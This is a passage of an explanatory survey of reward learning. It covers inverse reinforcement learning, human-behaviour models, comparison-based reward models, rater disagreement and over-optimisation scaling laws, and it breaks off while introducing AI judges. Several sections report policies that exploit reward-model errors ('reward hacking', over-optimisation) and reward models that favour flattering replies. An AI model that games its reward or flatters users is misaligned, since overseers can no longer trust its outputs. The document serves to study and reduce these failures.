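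The simplest behavioural model is optimality, which assumes that the person always takes a best action. Noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality) assumes that people make mistakes, but make worse mistakes less often. In state s, the person takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliable the person is. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that the person maximises reward plus the entropy bonus described earlier.

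### What unlimited data would reveal

Suppose a person walks to the far goal, which is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. Under the optimality model, the near exit is worth at most 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29, to them. It could be worth 0 or 7, and watching the same walk again would not show which. An agent trained on either reward will also walk to the goal, so the ambiguity does no harm while the goal stays where it is. If the goal moves one step further away, its value from the start falls to 0.9⁴ × 10, or 6.56. An agent that values the exit at 0 still walks to the goal, but one that values it at 7 takes the exit.

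Watching the person in the changed building would help. If they now take the exit, it must be worth between 6.56 and 7.29 to them.

Mistakes also help an observer infer the reward, provided they follow the assumed pattern. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, someone who values the exit at 7 walks only 57% of the time, because the two routes are almost equally good, while someone who values it at 0 walks 99.9% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the value of the exit from how often the person takes it.

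Skalse and colleagues prove how much each kind of behaviour reveals about the reward, given unlimited data. Optimal behaviour determines the reward only up to the optimality-preserving changes described earlier, and only if the person takes every optimal action some of the time. If they might leave out some optimal actions, a reward of 0 everywhere explains anything they do, because it makes every action optimal. Noisily rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution, so it reveals how the person ranks all policies in that environment.

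That ranking may not hold if the dynamics change. The transfer theorem, mentioned earlier as a reason to distrust simulators, also applies to inferred rewards. In the version of the walk whose third step ends in a pit one time in five, the person's real reward for that step might be 0 whether they cross or fall. An algorithm could instead infer −13.3 for crossing and 53.3 for falling. The average is still 0.8 × (−13.3) + 0.2 × 53.3 ≈ 0, so the inferred reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly.

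Suppose a repair cuts falls to one in twenty. Under the real reward, the value of the walk rises from 5.83 to 6.93. Under the inferred reward, the third step now averages −10, so the value of the walk falls to about −1.2. If the exit is worth 3, an agent using the inferred reward starts to avoid the route even though the repair made it safer.

Even a tiny change in the dynamics can cause such a distortion, although a smaller change requires more extreme rewards. A designer can remove this kind of ambiguity by making the reward depend only on the state and the action, but must then assume that the person doesn't care separately about crossing and falling.

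### When the model of the person is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the algorithm has the right model of human behaviour. In practice, every model is wrong to some degree, because people discount future rewards inconsistently, misjudge risks and repeat mistakes.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each model can handle. The optimality model can't handle any, since it treats every slip as a best action. Noisy rationality recovers the right optimal policies from anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of their mistakes. It recovers the person's whole ranking of policies only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, although the algorithm can be wrong about β. Neither guarantee holds for a person who values the walk more but takes the exit 60% of the time, perhaps out of impatience.

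None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policy if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct assumption does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although in 2022 they had expected that it would. They used a version of the STARC distance in which 0 means that two rewards rank policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in either assumption, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

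A two-step detour shows why. Suppose two reward functions are identical, except that the second gives 900 more for the first step of the detour and 1,000 less for the second step. A person who discounts at 0.9 behaves the same under both, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. At a discount factor of 0.91, the detour is worth 10 less under the second function. An algorithm that assumes 0.91 receives the same behaviour data whichever reward the person has, and no single inferred reward can be close to both.

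Mistaken assumptions about the dynamics cause the same problem. On a slippery grid, a robot that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

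Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse which route the inferred reward favours. Raising the exit's value from 7.28 to 7.30 reverses the ranking of the two routes but, as with the entropy bonus, barely changes how often a person with β = 1 takes each one. An error of half a percentage point in measuring that frequency is enough to confuse the two rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness, even if the algorithm ignores very small rewards. In this case, confusing the two would lose almost no reward, so the error matters only if someone uses the inferred reward elsewhere.

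These are worst cases, and many of them depend on rewards that few people would have, such as 900 and −1,000 for the two halves of a detour. If the designer knows that only the goal and the exit carry reward, using the wrong discount factor only changes the estimated ratio of their rewards, as in the earlier comparison of 0.9 and 0.95. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples, but the true reward must then be among those that remain.

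Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they begin with a worst case of their own. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the error in the human model by how far the assumed action probabilities are from the true ones. For any environment with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. The error can grow without limit if the parameters are unbounded.

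Suppose actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and the algorithm sees one action close to 1 and infers that the person likes high numbers. In fact, the person likes low numbers but is strongly attracted to a tiny range around the number observed. The range is so narrow that the attraction barely changes their behaviour overall, but the data happen to fall inside it. Hong and colleagues consider this construction unlikely in practice, because the attraction has to match the data.

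Their positive result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action that has become less popular never becomes more popular again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

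where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the average covers the states the person actually visits. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound. The condition can fail even in a simple navigation task, however, and the bounds for particular biases are loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 10 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the limit on the model error comes out at 400, which rules out almost nothing.

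In three grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. They then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model came closer to the real players' behaviour, and small errors in the model never produced a huge error in the reward.

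Each experiment inferred only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate exploit. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure the plain distance between parameters, which is misleading for the reasons given earlier, and assume that the data single out one reward. The two sets of results are compatible. A slightly wrong model of people seems tolerable when the designer already knows the form of the reward and needs only a few numbers, but there is no such assurance when the form is also unknown.

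### Separating wants from mistakes

An obvious remedy is to learn how people err instead of assuming it. Hong and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues found an irrational person can even reveal more about their reward than an optimal one, if the algorithm correctly models the kind of irrationality involved.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't supply this knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to suit. The person who walks past the exit could be any of these:

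| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| The goal more than the exit | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing at all | By walking this way whatever the rewards |
| To do exactly what they do at each step | By taking the highest immediate reward |
| The exit more than the goal | By making the choices a sensible person with the opposite wants would make |

More observation doesn't help. Even if the observer could predict every action in every situation, all four descriptions would still fit.

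When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. But with a short addition, any program that outputs a reward and a planner can run the planner on the reward to obtain the behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These empty explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so a person's true reward is about as simple as its exact opposite.

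The last premise is that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones. It must specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what a person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also settle which of the person's choices count as mistakes, though people from different cultures disagree about this and even one person's judgements change over time. If the premise is true, a preference for simplicity favours the empty explanations over the right one.

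Armstrong and Mindermann call this last premise a conjecture, and it is the easiest to doubt, but the problem of the reversed sign does not depend on it. Another objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they assume a language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in any ordinary language.

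Another possible reply is that apparent biases are efficient shortcuts for the environments in which people evolved, so evolution supplies the missing theory of the planner. They answer that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult and would require assuming that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

An obvious objection is that people infer each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and propose building them into the algorithm. Even the weak assumption that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random rules out the last row of the table, but it isn't enough to determine how large each bias is.

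Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data before inferring the reward, and met significant practical difficulties. Other researchers write specific biases into their model of human behaviour by hand, such as a sharper preference for immediate rewards or a dislike of risk. This brings the model closer to real people, but they have to decide in advance which biases matter.

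### Written rewards as evidence

In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the behaviour to be explained is the writing of the reward function itself. The agent assumes that the designer chose the written reward because it worked well where they tested it. The probability that a designer with a given intended reward would write a particular proxy is taken to be proportional to

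e^(β × intended value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the test environment)

Suppose a designer tests a robot in a building without pits and writes a reward of 10 for the goal and 0 for everything else. The written reward for a pit is 0, but −100 or 5 would have produced the same behaviour in the test. The 0 is therefore no evidence about pits, and all three values remain possible. A robot that plans cautiously over these possibilities goes round the first pit it meets. But it also avoids a harmless new carpet, because the designer didn't test that either.

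Inverse reward design assumes that the designer understood the test environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) drop this assumption in *Expectation Alignment*. In their account, the user starts with expectations about how often the agent should visit certain states, such as never entering the pit and reaching the goal at least sometimes. The user then writes a reward, believing that its optimal policies would meet those expectations. The reward is misspecified if an optimal policy in the real environment violates any of them.

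Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the user confuses the switches, every reward that looks right to the user sends the agent to the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no single true reward to recover, and that an algorithm should look for the user's expectations instead. The example is weaker than it seems, because it attaches rewards to pressing the switches, and a reward for arriving in the safe state would work whichever switch led there.

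Their point also applies beyond the switches. A user who thinks a robot can't climb onto the table won't penalise it for doing so, and nothing in the written reward will show that the penalty was left out. Their proposed algorithm infers from the written reward what the user may have expected, then queries the user about what remains unclear.

### Corrections and environment edits

A person standing next to a robot can also push its arm. The push shows that the person prefers the new path, but rarely why. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe someone dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop. The same movement also takes the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so a learner can fit the correction while learning the wrong preference. One earlier remedy was to update only the feature that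 the push changed most.

Ngui and colleagues let the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Since the robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, the reason for the edit must involve the moved object. People can also use edits to express preferences they couldn't express by pushing the robot, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

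In one simulated test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop that stood next to a harmless cup. When trained on corrections to the robot's path, every learning method marked the area where the two objects had first stood as the one to avoid, and none learned that the laptop was what mattered. When trained on edits that moved the laptop, a model that described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right rule. Models that inferred the relations between objects marked too wide an area, but they did better when the rule was to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

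Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections and edits themselves. They have not yet tested whether ordinary users would choose informative edits, or would move the laptop and the cup together because that is quicker.

### When the evidence conflicts

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources of evidence leave different ambiguities about the reward, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. This assumes that the algorithm models both sources correctly, but in practice what a user writes may conflict with what they do.

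Suppose the code gives a reward of 8 for the exit, and the algorithm initially assigns an 80% probability to 8 being the true value and 20% to 5. It then observes the user walking to the goal. With β = 1, the probability of a walk is 33% if the exit is worth 8 and 91% if it is worth 5, as in the earlier example of reward repair. The probability that 8 is correct falls to 59% after one walk and 35% after two. If the algorithm is set to model a much less reliable user, with β = 0.1, it takes ten walks for 5 to become the more likely value.

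The outcome of the conflict thus depends on a setting for how reliable people are, and neither the code nor the walks reveal it on their own. The calculation also has to choose between 8 and 5, even if the user walked for a reason the reward function leaves out, such as exercise. An algorithm can guard against this by checking how well any of its candidate rewards explains the person's behaviour. Bobu and colleagues, whose work Ngui and colleagues build on, do this for demonstrations and corrections.

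### Assistance games

The methods above usually infer a single reward, which the agent then maximises. In an assistance game, the agent remains uncertain about the reward and takes that uncertainty into account when choosing actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot's best policy therefore includes watching, asking and waiting whenever these increase the expected reward.

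Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the exit being worth 5 and a 40% probability to it being worth 9. The exit is worth 6.6 on average, so if the robot has to act at once, it should walk and collect 7.29. If it can ask first, it will walk if the exit is worth 5 and exit if it is worth 9, for an average of 0.6 × 7.29 + 0.4 × 9, or 7.97. Asking is worthwhile if it reduces the robot's reward by less than 0.68. The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask, so no one has to program it to do so.

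The person's best behaviour also changes. Someone who knows that the robot is learning may demonstrate in order to teach, for example by showing both routes instead of just taking the better one. An algorithm that assumes the person is simply maximising reward would misinterpret this demonstration.

The robot stops asking as it becomes more confident. If it puts only a 5% probability on the exit being worth 9, asking is worth less than 0.09, so a robot that loses 0.5 by asking will walk without asking. That is reasonable if the confidence is justified. But the robot still learns about the reward through a model of how the person behaves, so the problems with wrong models described above apply here too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which a misspecified model of the person's reward led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. The robot's uncertainty protects the person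 only if the robot still gives the true reward a meaningful probability.

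## What happens when human ratings replace the reward?

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a reward function for it or demonstrate it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method for this situation. A human trainer watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals, which replace the environment's reward. A model learns to predict H(s,a), the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

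A TAMER agent doesn't add up signals over future steps, because a trainer's approval already reflects where an action leads. This removes the approval loop, in which an agent keeps stepping back from the goal to earn more approval. If a trainer gives 3 for every step towards the goal and 0 for a step back, an agent next to the goal compares only those two values and takes the step that reaches the goal.

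The agent usually doesn't need to explore at random, because the trainer's negative signals lower the prediction for a disliked action until another action has a higher one. In two test tasks, people without technical training taught agents a good policy in far fewer attempts than standard learning algorithms needed. But the trainer's signals are the entire specification, so if the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists, the agent may never try it.

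### Ratings that depend on the learner

Knox and Stone suspected that H was a "moving target", because trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's ratings depend on how the agent has been behaving. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares, but the dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, it crossed the green squares, took a detour around them or followed the shortest permitted route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows how people rated its first step in that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

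| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same in all three groups, so a fixed reward function would have scored it the same each time. People instead praised it as an improvement or punished it as a failure to improve.

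MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model a rating as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and then following the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is 0, yet people gave that dog the lowest ratings. The model explains why the sign of the ratings changes, but people also seem to judge the dog partly by a standard that doesn't depend on its past behavior.

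The COACH algorithm uses human ratings in place of the reward in a policy-gradient update. A positive rating makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the ratings equal the advantages on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

With TAMER, praising a behavior can make a robot stop doing it. In one experiment, researchers gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward. TAMER learns to predict the numerical value of each rating, so one small reward lowered the prediction for staying still below the prediction for driving.

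With COACH, a trainer taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned three of them but failed at the other two, which combined simpler skills. The test shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but because the trainer was one of the researchers, it doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Live rating requires a person to watch the agent throughout training, which is impractical for a language model that writes millions of replies. Developers instead ask people to compare two recordings or two replies, and train a reward model to predict the answers. Most of them assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

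P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Preference-Based Reward Repair uses the same formula for whole episodes.

Fitting adjusts the scores to minimise a loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer. If three of four raters prefer a to b, the loss is lowest when a's score is log 3 (about 1.10) higher than b's, because the model then predicts 75%. The loss is then 0.56, compared with 0.69 for equal scores, and it can't fall further because the raters disagree. In practice, a neural network computes the score from the text, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared.

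The reward model then trains the policy. In the standard procedure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually the version from before this training. The algorithm maximises

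average score − β × KL

where β is a weight and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the new policy's replies of log(new probability / reference probability). If the reference model gives a certain reply 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, KL is log 100, or about 4.6.

### When raters disagree

Suppose three raters rank replies A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that predicted these votes exactly would have to place A above B by log 2, or 0.69, B above C by the same amount, and C above A by the same amount. No scores can do this, because the three differences must add up to 0.

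The best fit gives all three replies the same score, just as it would if the raters had answered at random. A trivial imbalance in the data then decides the outcome. If the data include one of the votes for A over B twice, A gets the highest score, and an agent that maximises the score always chooses A, although two of the three raters prefer C to A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is, which criterion they applied and what mistakes they tend to make.

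A reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks replies by their average win rate against all the other replies, if the data are unlimited and include every pair equally often. This happens because, leaving aside a small penalty that keeps scores finite, the training loss is lowest when each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores must follow the same order as the actual win rates. This ranking is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

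The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three raters rank the replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The three raters who prefer A could also make A win by falsely ranking C above B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

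Raters sometimes answer strategically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports Treiman and colleagues' finding that people adjust their answers when they believe the answers will train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Buyl and colleagues found that raters have wide discretion in interpreting principles such as "helpful" and "harmless", and often interpret them differently.

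Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 1.2, so including it is better than leaving it out. But responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

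Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is still correct if disagreement follows the same pattern for every reply, as it might if raters were merely careless. It can be wrong when some replies matter far more to some people than to others. However, a method that gave full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the ranking.

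### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores, so it can distinguish a reply that everyone finds acceptable from one that some raters love and others hate. They tested it on a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. The reward models' input did not include which criterion the raters had used.

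The researchers then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The cautious version scores each reply near the bottom of its range.

| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Chose the reply that people found more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
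| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution nearly halved the error rate of the standard model trained on both kinds of data and reduced helpfulness only slightly. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot on them. Caution isn't a general solution to disagreement. In the Pell Grant example, the low end of the range for the grant information is −1, so a cautious chatbot would leave that information out too.

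If the developer records who gave each answer, they can also model each rater separately. In the example with three raters and a cycle, three separate models could reproduce all three rankings. But the chatbot still has to give one reply, so the developer must choose a rule for combining the rankings, and no rule can satisfy every majority in a cycle. With separate models, the developer chooses that rule explicitly, whereas pooling the comparisons applies the Borda count by default.

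### What a comparison measures

So far, we have assumed that the rater compares the things being scored. For clips of an agent at work, it isn't obvious what the rater is comparing. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which here means how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

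regret = Σ (V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s,a)), summed over the steps of the clip

where V⋆ and Q⋆ are the optimal values of states and actions. Suppose every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

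The researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. The regret model therefore describes people's choices better, but neither model describes them well. Rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there was little data, but both models were good enough when there was a lot.

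If people compare clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they use partial return, the mistake is often harmless. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the algorithm then learns the negative of each step's regret, which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. An agent trained with this as its reward still does best by always taking a best action. Using it is equivalent to shaping the original reward with the ideal potential.

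The learned reward for a best action may not be exactly 0. Adding the same number to the reward at every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so the comparisons can't determine that number. As with the per-step bonuses and penalties described earlier, a positive number can keep an undiscounted agent going forever, and a negative one can make it end the episode too soon.

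Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, with a program supplying the comparisons. They compared agents that added up the learned numbers with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy ended the episode. They could reduce the problem by extending the data past the end of the episode with steps that had a reward of 0.

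*SP3O* (2026) uses a model between the two, because the regret model assumes that a rater understands the environment well enough to know the best action everywhere. The choice matters less for chatbots, since people usually compare single replies to the same prompt. It will matter more if people start comparing long stretches of work by AI agents.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people judge clips instead of changing the model of their preferences. When they displayed each clip's partial return or regret, people's answers fitted the corresponding model better. This isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the true reward. Training people to judge by one of the two measures also worked, but people who learned to judge by regret did not keep doing so in a new game, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases.

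### A perfect fit with the wrong policy

Even if raters follow the assumed model exactly, a reward model can predict every comparison and still produce the wrong policy. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, a safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it averages 0.5. A rater who always prefers the clip with more reward will rank a win first, the safe action second and a loss last. A reward model that gives 9 for a win and leaves the other rewards unchanged predicts the same ranking, but the risky action then averages −0.5, so the agent chooses the safe one.

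As with demonstrations, the frequency of mistakes would reveal the size of the difference only in theory. A rater who follows that model would prefer the safe outcome to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Nobody collects enough comparisons of a single pair to tell these rates apart.

A reward model can also have a low average error but a large error on rare replies. Suppose it scores one kind of bad reply 10 points too high and every other reply correctly. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 replies in the data, the average error is 0.01. A policy that maximises the score may give only that kind of reply, which raises the average error to 10. The Mirage reward function led agents into a trap in the same way.

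Limiting KL reduces this risk. Always giving the overrated reply requires a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9. With KL limited to 0.37, the policy can give that reply at most about 10% of the time, so the average error is at most about 1.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score on a reward model keeps rising while its true quality levels off or falls. Measuring it with people would require an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured how the policies scored on the gold model.

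One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

and α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when KL is 6.25 and is back to 0 when KL reaches 25. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

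Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores arises because selecting replies with high proxy scores also selects for errors that raise those scores. If a proxy score is the true score plus random noise that varies just as much, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise. This can't explain why the gold score eventually falls, because the other half of each further gain would still be real. The fall requires a different kind of error, such as the reward model seriously overrating some replies.

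Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and it reached its peak at almost the same KL. In Pan and colleagues' experiments with written rewards, by contrast, larger networks often exploited flaws that smaller ones missed. Two policy sizes are too few to settle whether larger policies over-optimise more.

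Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. K determines how selective the policy can be, and M determines how much information it has to select with. Once K exceeds log M, a higher limit brings no further benefit and increases the risk of over-optimisation. The developer should therefore raise the limit only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

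In the experiments, the best gain at each amount of data closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the pattern continued, increasing the gain by as much again as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on log M fitted almost as well and would put that total at 150 million. The pattern still held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human raters or with full reinforcement learning, since they selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model.

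Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Direct preference optimisation and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy's probabilities act as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies over-optimisation in these methods, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that their performance also deteriorates when the policy moves far from the reference policy.

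### Staying close and using several reward models

Staying close to a reference policy limits the damage from errors in the reward model but doesn't correct them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It raised the proxy score reachable at a given KL, but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimised, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain.

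Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust replies on which they disagree. If five models score a reply at 9, 8, 9, 2 and 8, the average is 7.2, but a cautious developer might use the lowest score, 2. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or other cautious adjustments reduced over-optimisation. These include 2025 work by Huang and colleagues and an earlier paper in which Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

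An ensemble works best against errors that differ from model to model, such as those caused by too few comparisons of some kind of reply. It can't detect an error that all the models learned from the same raters. If those raters prefer flattery, as some ChatGPT users may have before the GPT-4o update, all five models will give flattering replies high scores, and their agreement will make those scores look reliable.

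## What happens when written instructions and AI judges supply the reward?

A developer can't look inside a reward model and find the rule that gave a flattering reply a high score. An alternative is to write the rules in ordinary language and have another language model, called an AI judge, apply them. Words become a reward in five steps:

1. A developer writes an instruction or principle, such as "give safe and accurate medical advice".
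2. A person or a language model turns it into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to one particular question.
3. The model in training writes several answers to that question.
4. The judge decides, for each answer, which criteria it meets.
5. A program turns these decisions into a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The usual formula for the last step is

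reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, summed over the criteria

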